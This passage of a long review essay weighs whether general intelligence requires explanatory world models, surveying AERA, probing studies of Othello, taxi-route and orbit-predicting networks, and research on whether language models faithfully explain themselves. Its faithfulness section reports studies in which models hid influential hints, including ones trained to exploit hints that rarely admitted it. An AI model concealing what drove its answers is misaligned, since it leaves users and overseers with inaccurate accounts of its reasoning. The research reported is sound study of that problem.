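*Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation* (Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson, 2024) describes how such a system could represent arguments explicitly. A plan is a chain of causal steps leading to a goal. Anything that would make one of the steps fail is an attack on the plan, and anything that would prevent the attack is a counterattack. An explanation is a consistent set of arguments that counters every known attack.

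Their example is an agent walking to a water hole. It sees a dark shape on the path and remembers having seen a snake nearby, which gives it an argument against its plan. It throws a stone at the shape. If the shape doesn't move, the agent can conclude that it isn't a snake and carry on. If someone asked why the agent threw the stone, the answer would come from the same arguments that led it to do so.

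This is explanation in a much stronger sense than multiplying probabilities. However, Eberding and colleagues say that AERA was choosing actions by confidence and could not yet handle conflicting goals or competing ways to achieve them. They were adding explicit arguments to deal with this. In 2021 Thórisson had called the approach behind AERA the only one known to have demonstrated the kind of autonomous general learning he had in mind. Either AERA did this without weighing explicit arguments against one another, which casts doubt on the strong reading of the explanation hypothesis, or it needed such arguments to be general, and the demonstrations were less general than he suggested.

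OpenAERA goes further, claiming that AERA systems excel at handling novelty, unlike contemporary AI. The interview and the robot arm are too limited to support this comparison. Even if AERA learned everything its designers hope for, that would show only that its methods are sufficient for general learning. Showing that they are necessary would require ruling out the alternatives, most importantly neural networks.

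### Whether neural networks learn cumulatively

Thórisson wrote in 2021 that no neural network yet learned cumulatively. In *cumulative learning*, a system constantly fits new information into what it already knows, filling gaps, correcting mistakes and deleting what is out of date. He pointed out that a typical network does all its learning in one long training session, and then its designers switch the learning off. He thought a future network might learn cumulatively, but only after significant changes in line with his principles.

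The title of *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) suggests that some researchers still share the complaint. The underlying problem is that a network spreads its knowledge across a very large number of internal values. Training a language model on new material changes values that also support older abilities, and the model may lose some of those abilities. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, and it is what one would expect if Thórisson is right that a learner must be able to revise parts of its knowledge separately.

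But a language model can take in new information without changing these values. If its owner tells it that the dishwasher has been replaced, it can use that fact for the rest of the conversation. A system built around the model can save the fact in a file, read it next week and delete it when it is no longer true. The system can therefore fill gaps, correct mistakes and remove old information, which is a simple form of cumulative learning.

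Notes are a reasonable place to record a separate fact, such as that a seal is worn. They are much less useful for skills that are difficult to put into words, such as judging how hard to grip a wet glass, and a robot has to learn many of these. Good notes also don't have to contain explanations. A robot that might be in either of two kitchens, for instance, may need only a label for each.

*Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (2025) proposes a more ambitious combination, in which an AI scientist would have a long-lasting memory and a network of concepts linked by cause and effect. Experiments would remove false links and strengthen the ones that held up. This is close to what Thórisson wants, but a neural network would supply part of the foundation. The proposal is a design for future systems, not evidence of what present ones can do.

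*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* makes a more fundamental criticism of language models. Once engineers fix a model's structure, vocabulary and maximum input length, they have also fixed the set of probability distributions over the next word that it can produce. Training can only select from this set, and letting the model think for longer changes only how it picks its words. The paper concludes that the model's hypotheses form a closed set, which would conflict with Thórisson's second step.

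The premise is correct but shows little. A typewriter with a fixed set of keys and a thousand sheets of paper can also produce only a fixed family of texts, but that family includes every undiscovered theory that would fit on the paper. The difficulty is finding the good texts. Any machine with fixed memory has a limit of this kind, including a computer running AERA. A language model can get around the limit on its input by keeping notes.

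### Whether neural networks reason

Thórisson also wrote that the reasoning of neural networks was "limited at best" and that they did not explain anything to themselves or others. This is no longer true. Companies now train language models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, in which a model can state two hypotheses, compare them with the evidence and reject one. Levent Alpöge, who guided the search that led to the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, credits Claude with a crucial suggestion. It would be surprising for a system that could barely reason to make such a suggestion.

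Mathematics is a favourable case because its rules don't change and a computer can check each step. Epoch AI's October 2026 task, inventing a new training method, was closer to the situation in Thórisson's argument. The two models had to form hypotheses about something unfamiliar, run experiments and interpret the results. Both fell far short of the human method and overstated their results. This was only one task, but it suggests that they were still weak at judging their own hypotheses, an ability that steps 5 to 7 require.

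The success of these models is partly good news for Thórisson. A hypothesis that a model has written down is a separate thing that it can return to and criticise, and a sentence such as "the floor is wet because the seal is worn" is an explicit statement about a cause. Models became better at difficult problems when companies trained them to work in this way. If only the function matters, as he says it does, then the models are doing some of what he thought general learners must do. (Whether the written steps are what actually produces an answer is a separate question, about whether the model's explanations are faithful.)

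On the other hand, Thórisson thought that neural networks lacked the foundation for this kind of reasoning. But they learned to write down and compare hypotheses largely through further training, without a separate store of causal models or a special mechanism for abduction. Supporters of the explanation hypothesis can still say that general learning needs explanation, but they have less reason to think it needs a system like AERA.

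### Mugan's composable models

Jonathan Mugan reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in The Gradient's *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models* (2021), published the same year as Thórisson's paper. Mugan begins with the Sphex wasp, which puts stunned crickets in its nest to feed its young. The wasp leaves each cricket at the edge of the nest, goes in to check the nest, and then comes out to fetch the cricket. If an experimenter moves the cricket a short distance away during the check, the wasp drags it back to the edge and checks again. Observers have seen it repeat this up to 40 times. A wasp with a model of why it was checking would know that it didn't need to check again.

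Mugan argues that an intelligent machine needs many models and must be able to combine them, since nobody can prepare a separate model for every situation. A person who knows about rocks and sticks can think of tying a rock to a stick to hit something harder. Equations also combine easily. For example, 3x + 4 = y and x = 15 + z together give y = 49 + 3z, but somebody first has to decide what x, y and z stand for. Neural networks, by contrast, can start from raw images, but in Mugan's view their knowledge is hard to take apart and recombine.

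This supports Thórisson's conclusion that models must have parts, and it is easier to defend because it does not depend on the claim that learning is a process of argument. Mugan wants models to contain long chains of causes, so that a machine can keep answering "why?" as a parent does for a small child, but does not say that a machine must build an explanation each time it learns something. Mugan also expects the solution to involve neural networks, probably more modular ones.

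Mugan compared the AI of 2021 to the wasp and warned that a machine can pass a test by learning superficial patterns. Researchers cannot easily look inside a child's head to check for this, but they can look inside a neural network. Mugan suggested counting the models there and measuring how often the network reuses each one in different situations.

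## What experiments show about world models inside trained networks

Researchers have begun looking inside neural networks for world models, as Mugan suggested. They mostly study small networks that learn about a tiny world, such as a board game, because they can check a network's model only if they know exactly how its world works. Unlike the agents in Richens and colleagues' experiment, these networks start without any model of their world, so any model they contain must have come from training.

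One way to test for a world model is to train a *probe*, a small separate program that predicts the state of the world from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the network may not use it. Similarly, a plumber can tell from a dishwasher's noise which stage it has reached, though the machine doesn't use the noise for anything. Researchers therefore also alter the activity so that the probe predicts a different state, and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

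The other kind of test uses only behaviour and checks whether it is consistent with a single world. For example, if two sets of directions lead a robot to the same spot in the kitchen, the same moves should be possible afterwards. If the robot treats the two cases differently, either it has no coherent model of the kitchen or it has one but isn't using it properly.

### The Othello network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, such as "C5" and "E3". They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal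 moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorization alone cannot explain the low error rates.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, while probes of the same kind were wrong about at least 25% when the network's internal values were random. The researchers then changed the network's activity until the probe classified one square differently, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average; they would have contained 2.68 if the change had not affected them. The method worked just as well for boards that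 no legal game can produce, which could not have appeared in the training data.

Only fairly complex probes had worked, and a complex probe may do some of the calculation itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) re-examined the same network and found that a simple probe is enough if it classifies discs as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white. This makes it quite clear that the network has an implicit model of the board and uses it to predict moves.

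### The taxi networks

Making legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, with no information about the board.

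They therefore tested for consistency, using networks trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride listed a starting point, a destination and moves such as "north" or "south-west", and the networks learned to predict the next move. One network learned from the shortest routes, and another from random wandering. The shortest-route network found the best possible route for 97% of new pairs of places.

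It did much worse on consistency. When two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the network should have allowed the same continuations after both. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network scored 0.50. When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, they had to include streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. Occasional random errors could not explain this, because adding them at the same rate to correct routes gave a map much closer to the real one.

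When Vafa and colleagues forced detours by replacing 1% of the shortest-route network's moves with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%.

The taxi networks had learned only from directions and were not large language models, but Communications of the ACM's *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn’t Have a Coherent Understanding* summarised the study as showing that even the best large language models do not form a true model of the world. Vafa and colleagues did test some language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer but scored only 0.21 for consistency on similar puzzles.

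In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of the taxi networks and found a large difference between them. The table combines their results with those of the 2024 detour tests. An intersection counts as recovered if a probe could identify it at least 90% of the time when the taxi was there.

| Training routes | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 1% detours | Intersections recovered | Street connections recovered |
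|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 13% | 24% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 99.6% | 89% |

The random-walk network has an accurate map after all. When Beckmann and colleagues altered its record of where the taxi was, it usually chose the right move for the new position. Its mistakes come mainly from losing track of the taxi's position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, so when the signal for the current intersection is weak, the pattern for another can override it. This happens mostly late in long rides when the destination is still far away, a situation that was very rare in training. In a test with unusually distant destinations, strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%.

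The original conclusion fits the shortest-route network much better. That network represents the direction of its destination reasonably well, but its map is very incomplete. A larger network trained on slightly varied shortest routes also had a poor map, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The more likely reason is that training only on the best routes doesn't show a network where the other streets go. Vafa and colleagues saw the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced unexpected moves, but one trained on random games played almost perfectly.

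Behaviour alone therefore could not show whether the random-walk network had a bad map or was using a good one badly. The 2025 theorem on recovering a model from an agent's behaviour avoids this problem by assuming the agent is competent at every goal.

### Orbits without gravity

A street map shows where each move leads, but it does not explain anything. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested for something closer to an explanation. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples. According to this law, the force between a planet and its sun is

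F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). They then trained it a little further on examples of the force on a planet and had it predict the force at other points, because they reasoned that a learner with the right model should need only a few examples.

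The predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described the predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They found five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

One could object that an orbit does not reveal the planet's mass, because light and heavy planets follow almost the same path. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each new orbit in the training examples, so only the distance still varied. They also tried a network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its predictions fitted another nonsensical law.

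A more general worry about the method is that further training changes the network being tested. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that such training can corrupt the physics a network has already learned.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of planets in five solar systems, with ten true forces for each. The models predicted the remaining forces badly. However, the researchers did not tell them that the numbers were forces, and the companies that make the models have all since released much stronger ones.

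*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the failure depended on how Vafa and colleagues had built the network. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated words, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had done.

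To get from Kepler to Newton, they let the network see only the most recent positions. Over a short time step, Newton's laws imply that

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun. A network given a long stretch of the orbit can extend the ellipse without calculating this pull, but one given only two positions has to calculate it. Liu and colleagues found that networks given a short stretch of the orbit did represent the force.

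General-purpose networks can therefore learn part of Newton's explanation as well as Kepler's description. But Liu and colleagues already knew which law they were looking for, and they chose a restriction that made the force useful for prediction. When the network could use a longer stretch of the past, it learned ellipses, which were enough for its predictions. Results for video are also mixed. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) finds that models trained only to predict pixels learn to reproduce physical laws "to varying degrees".

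### Marcus and Alexander on unreliable models

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that language models lack proper models of the world. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, part of a 2022 exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander, he accepted that newer language models made fewer mistakes. He attributed this mostly to more data about how people use words, and offered to bet that he and a colleague could find many failures of physical and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day. By 2025 he was arguing that language models have no stable model of the world that they can update.

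If a family moves its glasses to a different cupboard, a robot with a stable, updatable model would look there from then on, while a robot without one might go back to the old cupboard because most people keep glasses there. In *Statistics versus Understanding*, Marcus describes image generators that followed common patterns instead of what somebody had asked for. They had trouble drawing people writing with their left hand, and they tended to draw watches showing 10:10, the usual time in watch advertisements.

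Alexander thinks that people's models are incomplete too. He asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions, and the child got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Few people would conclude from small children's many mistakes that they have no model of the world. He suspects that people who are dreaming or not concentrating would make similar errors. He thinks the brain starts with simple pattern-matching and gradually builds something like a world model, and that a large enough network might do the same.

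He also cites interviews by the psychologist Alexander Luria. Luria told an Uzbek peasant that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that a certain place always has snow. When Luria asked what colour the bears there were, the peasant would not say, because he had never seen them. This is weaker evidence than the child's answers, since the peasant may simply have been unwilling to talk about things he had not seen.

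The taxi networks give some support to both Marcus and Alexander. The shortest-route network resembles what Marcus describes, a system that has picked up useful patterns without learning how the streets connect. The random-walk network has a good model that it sometimes fails to use, which is closer to Alexander's picture of people. Alexander's argument shows that mistakes do not prove a system lacks a world model, but it gives no evidence that GPT-3 had one.

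### LeCun's case for learning by watching

LeCun agrees with Marcus that language models are not enough, but he expects the solution to be another kind of learned model. After 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he left to start AMI, which builds world models and has raised a reported $1 billion. In a July 2026 talk in Paris, reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he said that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence. He argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

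The models LeCun favours predict abstract features of the future and leave out unpredictable detail. When a glass falls on a hard floor, nobody can predict where each splinter will land, but a robot only needs to predict that there will be broken glass.

LeCun has also used household robots as evidence for years. He points out that language models pass difficult exams, while a ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher without special training and robots cannot. This suggests that text leaves out much of what a household robot needs. It doesn't show that the missing part is a world model, because robots also have clumsier hands than children, a poorer sense of touch and far fewer examples of movement to learn from. The comparison with what children see is limited too, since people blind from birth also learn how the world works. Even if LeCun is entirely right, his argument is for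 predictive models, so it supports thesis 1 much more than the explanatory half of thesis 2.

### How current models do on easy questions

Many of the mistakes that Marcus collected came from models now several years old. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, even though Kelly and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that at least one model had got wrong.

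The questions come in groups of four close variants. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each. The five best models averaged 86%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. A model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would get all sixteen answers right in only 61% of groups. The real models do better than this because many of their mistakes fall on the same few questions.

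The results do not show that the best models are less reliable than people, because people were not given the same consistency test. On a single try, without a calculator or other tools, people answered the original question in each group correctly 91% of the time.

Models and people find different things difficult. Among the questions that Kelly and colleagues considered for the test, people did best on those about pictures and worst on arithmetic and following rules. Models showed the opposite pattern, so a five-year-old is no longer a very good comparison for a language model.

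Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. Extra reasoning did little to help on questions about pictures. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, it raised consistency on these questions only from 67% to 70%, compared with a rise from 55% to 98% on mathematical questions. Other tests also found weaknesses in vision. On the spatial puzzles in *StateSight* (2026), the largest group of errors came from misperceiving or wrongly reconstructing the picture. In *GestaltBench* (2026), seven people averaged 66% on tasks that involve combining small visual cues into a whole. Every model had a median score of about 8% or less across the 12 kinds of task, although the best model beat people on one of them.

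Some errors in Kelly and colleagues' test are the kind Marcus describes. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a more familiar version of the question, for example by giving the standard answer to a riddle whose key condition had been changed. The best models still make this mistake, but now on a very small share of easy questions.

The visual errors are harder to interpret, because a model that misreads a picture may still have good information about the things in it, just as a person who miscounts the keys on a ring still knows what keys do. Similarly, the random-walk taxi network had learned the streets but sometimes failed to track its location. For a household robot, the difference between misreading a scene and lacking information about the objects in it may not matter much. A robot that cannot detect how close a glass is to the edge of the table may still knock it off, even if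 its model correctly predicts that a falling glass will break.

### Prediction and explanation

The Othello and random-walk networks show that training on prediction alone can produce a partial model of a world that the network can use. The shortest-route network shows that excellent predictions do not guarantee a good model. This lends some support to thesis 1, although none of these networks is a general agent.

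It is much less clear whether any of this supports thesis 2. Li and colleagues altered the board inside the Othello network and showed that the stored board causes the network's predictions, but not that the network has learned what causes what in its world. A network trained on the 100 evenings of kitchen records would predict a wet floor if researchers altered its activity so that it represented the dishwasher as on, whether or not the dishwasher leaks. To find out whether the network had a causal model, researchers would have to test whether it could predict what happens when somebody deliberately keeps the dishwasher off.

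An explanatory model must also have parts the system can reuse. Vafa and colleagues' test of forces came closest to checking for this, and their network failed. Liu and colleagues' network represents a force, but it would have to apply the same force to something other than an orbit, such as a falling apple, before one could say it had Newton's explanation.

The results for large language models do not settle the matter either. Only two of the 136 groups of questions in Kelly and colleagues' test concern cause and effect. Some language models have contributed to proofs of famous mathematical conjectures, so they probably contain something better than the taxi networks' maps. But it is hard to know what a probe should look for in them. Researchers could look for a board in the Othello network because they knew the exact board position at every move, whereas nobody has a comparable description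 of what an explanation of a leaking dishwasher should look like inside a language model.

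## Whether an intelligent system must be able to explain its own reasoning

Thesis 3 implies that a generally intelligent system must be able to answer questions such as why it expects a wet floor. But a language model's answer may be a sensible justification that doesn't faithfully explain its reasoning, so asking it, though perhaps easier, may not replace searching for the explanation inside its network.

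Suppose a robot puts the family's best glasses on the top shelf, and the owner asks why. Three abilities could be involved. The first is using a record of its own reasoning. If the robot has stored the fact that it rejected the bottom shelf because a toddler can reach it, it can reconsider when the owner fits a child lock. The second is reporting its reasoning to others, such as by telling the owner about the toddler. The third is reporting it faithfully, which requires that the toddler actually affected the decision.

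A robot can have some of these abilities without the others. It might keep a record that it cannot put into words. Or it might choose the top shelf only because most families in its training data keep glasses there, then mention the toddler because people often give that sort of reason.

Thórisson's version of thesis 3 requires only that the system use a record, since his explanations are for the learner itself. The more familiar version, that an AGI must give the rationale for its decisions, requires the system to report its reasons. This requirement is interesting only if the reports must be faithful, because otherwise any fluent chatbot could meet it by inventing reasons.

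### How well people explain themselves

People are generally intelligent by almost any definition, so if thesis 3 is correct, it must hold for them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have "little or no direct introspective access" to their higher mental processes.

In one of their studies, passers-by in a shopping centre judged four pairs of nylon stockings. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* confirms that the pairs were identical but that people strongly favoured those on the right. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by four to one, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare add that nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and that almost everyone denied its influence when the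 researchers asked about it directly. People gave all sorts of other reasons, and any that cited the better quality of the chosen pair must have been wrong.

Psychologists call this *confabulation*, giving a false explanation without intending to deceive. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a more striking case, now known as choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked people why they had chosen it. People missed most of the switches and often explained a choice they had not made.

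Both experiments involve quick choices with little at stake. People can explain a total they added up on paper much better than choices like these. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, observes that people cannot sample the activity of their own neurons but still give each other satisfactory explanations, as when an employee explains being late by saying that the bus did not come. Such an explanation can be correct without any special insight into one's own mind. The experiments show that a generally intelligent being can fail to explain some of its decisions and not notice, which refutes the strongest version of thesis 3, but they do not show that people can never explain themselves.

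A defender of the thesis can reply that people still check and correct their reasoning. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) describes how people turn inner cues, such as a sense that something is off, into explicit reports that help them correct errors. A person leaving the house may have this sense, go back and find the oven on.

This reply is good, but the person does not need to know what caused the feeling. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) mentions research in which people who seemed to know how well they would remember something were relying on shallow cues such as familiarity. A shallow cue can still be a useful warning. The reply therefore supports the claim that intelligent systems need to notice and correct their mistakes, which is weaker than the claim that they must be able to explain their reasoning.

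### Why written reasoning helps

Suppose someone asks a language model how many tiles cover a floor 17 tiles wide and 24 tiles long. The model does only a limited amount of calculation for each word it produces, so it may fail if it has to answer immediately. If it first writes that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it can read this record of its own reasoning and only has to add the two results.

A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record, because it leaves out the calculation inside the network that selects each word. Something in the conversation may also have settled the answer before the model wrote any reasons. If a kitchen is wet and its owner says "I expect it's the seal", a robot might agree only because the owner said so, and then write a paragraph about how seals wear out.

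Researchers can test how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning of Claude models short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answers changed. On some tasks the answer depended largely on the written steps, while on others the model would have given the same answer without them.

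### The hint experiments

Anthropic's "Reasoning models don't always say what they think" (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledges hints that change their answers. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. By Young's account, when the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity. When further training taught models to exploit hints, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

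Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer, and in 69.7% of these the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also depended on the kind of hint.

| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers that acknowledged it |
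|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

These percentages are imprecise measures of faithfulness. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests several possible explanations for the difference, including more explicit hints, changes to the model, and a broader standard for acknowledging a hint. A different method of judging the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%.

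An answer may also change for an unrelated reason and match the hint by chance, in which case the model is right not to mention the hint. This could matter most for the hint about an earlier conversation, which changed only about 11% of answers. Merely moving the target answer to the top of the list changed about 3%.

Even so, the models left out many real influences, especially in their final answers, which are usually all a robot's owner would hear. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers.

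Young's results give some support to the idea that better reasoning brings better self-explanation. The six models that were most accurate without hints all acknowledged at least 68% of the hints that influenced them, while five of the other six acknowledged 63% or less. But the exception, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, acknowledged 81% despite ranking eighth in accuracy, and even the best model failed to acknowledge about a tenth of the hints that influenced it.

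Tests that use hints may also make models' explanations look less faithful than they are on harder tasks. A hint lets the model answer without reasoning, so its written reasons can be an afterthought. If the model cannot solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, the text has to contain some of the reasoning behind its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that explanations may become more faithful when a task requires reasoning. Even so, a genuine calculation can leave out why the model chose that approach.

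### Whether models can observe themselves

A model might also be able to report on its internal activity directly, without relying on what it has written. Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published by Anthropic in 2025). To find a pattern for a concept such as dust, Lindsey recorded a model's activity when it was asked about the word "dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activity while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

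Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey added the pattern at the best strength and position in the network. The ordinary versions of Claude never reported an injected thought in 100 trials when he added nothing. Adding the patterns did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result.

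Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the switched photographs. Lindsey put an unsuitable word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally replied that the word was an accident. But when Lindsey had also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, it tended to reply that the word was intended. This suggests that the model was using some trace of its earlier activity to answer, and that a false trace could make its answer wrong.

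Lindsey's standard for introspection has four parts. A model's report of its internal state must be accurate and depend on that state, the model must not infer the state from its own earlier output, and it must represent the state as its own before reporting it. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence for the last part. The models also added details, such as how a thought "felt", that nobody could verify.

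Singh and colleagues argue that a model could pass the injection test by detecting that something is unusual, without knowing that anyone has altered its activity. They added trials in which the text told the model to be obsessed with a concept, without altering its activity. Two open models that had seemed to pass Lindsey's test often reported these texts as injected thoughts. When asked to choose between altered text, altered activity and neither, the models could not reliably tell the two alterations apart. The researchers could not run this test on the version of Claude that Lindsey studied. Their objection shows that detecting an injection isn't enough to establish introspection, though the models may still have some.

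Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the open model Gemma 3 27B and found that some parts of the network respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other parts that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the concept depends largely on different, later parts. The detection mechanism was absent before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When the researchers removed the network's tendency to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. So the model could detect far more than it normally reported, although it may have detected little more than a disturbance.

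*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows how easy such a task can be. The researchers disturbed a model's network activity during one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. Early in training the model did no better than chance (11.1%), while a simple probe reading the network's activity found the right sentence 98.3% of the time. At the end of basic training the model reached 89.6%, but it scored only 37.7% when the researchers disturbed a different layer. Even in a network with random values, the probe did much better than chance. A model that answers correctly can therefore report one easily available fact, but it may be no better at explaining why it recommended the top shelf.

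Training can improve models' self-reports. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a model was trained on a fixed set of explanations while its behaviour drifted away from what they described. The explanations it then gave matched its new behaviour better than the training explanations did. Barez and colleagues also report that models trained to disclose hidden objectives can do so accurately. Poor self-explanation may therefore result partly from how companies have trained their models, but success on the kinds of report that researchers trained and checked does not guarantee success on others.

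### Elton's self-explaining AI

In *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, Daniel Elton (2020) proposes building self-explanation into AI systems. He argues that neural networks are too complicated for people to understand fully, but that people trust each other without understanding each other's brains. He attributes this trust partly to people being able to explain their decisions and believing that the explanations match what went on in their heads. The experiments on confabulation weaken this analogy, since that belief is often mistaken.

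Elton's system would give a decision and an explanation, with a confidence level for each. A robot might give 90% confidence that the glasses belong on the top shelf but only 60% that the toddler is the reason. A warning light would come on whenever a case fell outside the range of the system's training data, such as a new type of cupboard.

It is difficult to check that a system's explanation has something to do with its decision. Elton discusses neural networks that examine scans of lung nodules (small growths). They predict whether a nodule is cancerous and also score features that doctors consider relevant, such as roundness. The designers presented these scores as explanations of the diagnosis. The two outputs share the network's early layers, but Elton objects that nobody had shown that the diagnosis depended on the scores.

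He proposes a measure based on mutual information (MI), which is how much one quantity reveals about another. Let D be the diagnosis, Aⱼ one of the features and Lᵢ the activity of one unit in the last layer that both outputs share. The relatedness of the feature to the diagnosis is

R(Aⱼ) = Σᵢ MI(Lᵢ, D) × MI(Lᵢ, Aⱼ).

A unit adds a lot to this sum if its activity is highly informative about both the feature and the diagnosis. If no unit is informative about both, the score is zero and the explanation looks irrelevant.

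A high score is less informative. Suppose that a unit responds to the size of a nodule, and that in the data large nodules tend to be both rounder and more often cancerous. The unit's activity then carries information about both roundness and the diagnosis, so roundness gets a positive score even if the network bases its diagnosis only on size. As in the example of the two kitchens, shared information does not show what causes what. Elton also suggests training a second model to predict the diagnosis from the features alone. If the second model does worse than the original, the original must be using something that its explanation leaves out.

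*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) makes the more basic criticism that the explanation comes from the same kind of network that people could not understand in the first place. A network that learns to explain itself from examples written by people learns to give convincing explanations, whether or not they are faithful to its reasoning. The paper found no known way to make such explanations faithful. The newer training results show some progress, but only on particular kinds of report.

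The confidence levels have a similar weakness. Barez and colleagues warn that models can express high confidence when explaining calculations they have not learned to analyse. The warning light looks more practical, because engineers can test it with unfamiliar cases and the system does not have to explain anything.

### What outsiders can verify

The alternative to self-explanation is *interpretability*, in which outsiders study the network to work out how it reaches its decisions. Researchers took this approach when they probed and altered the Othello and taxi networks.

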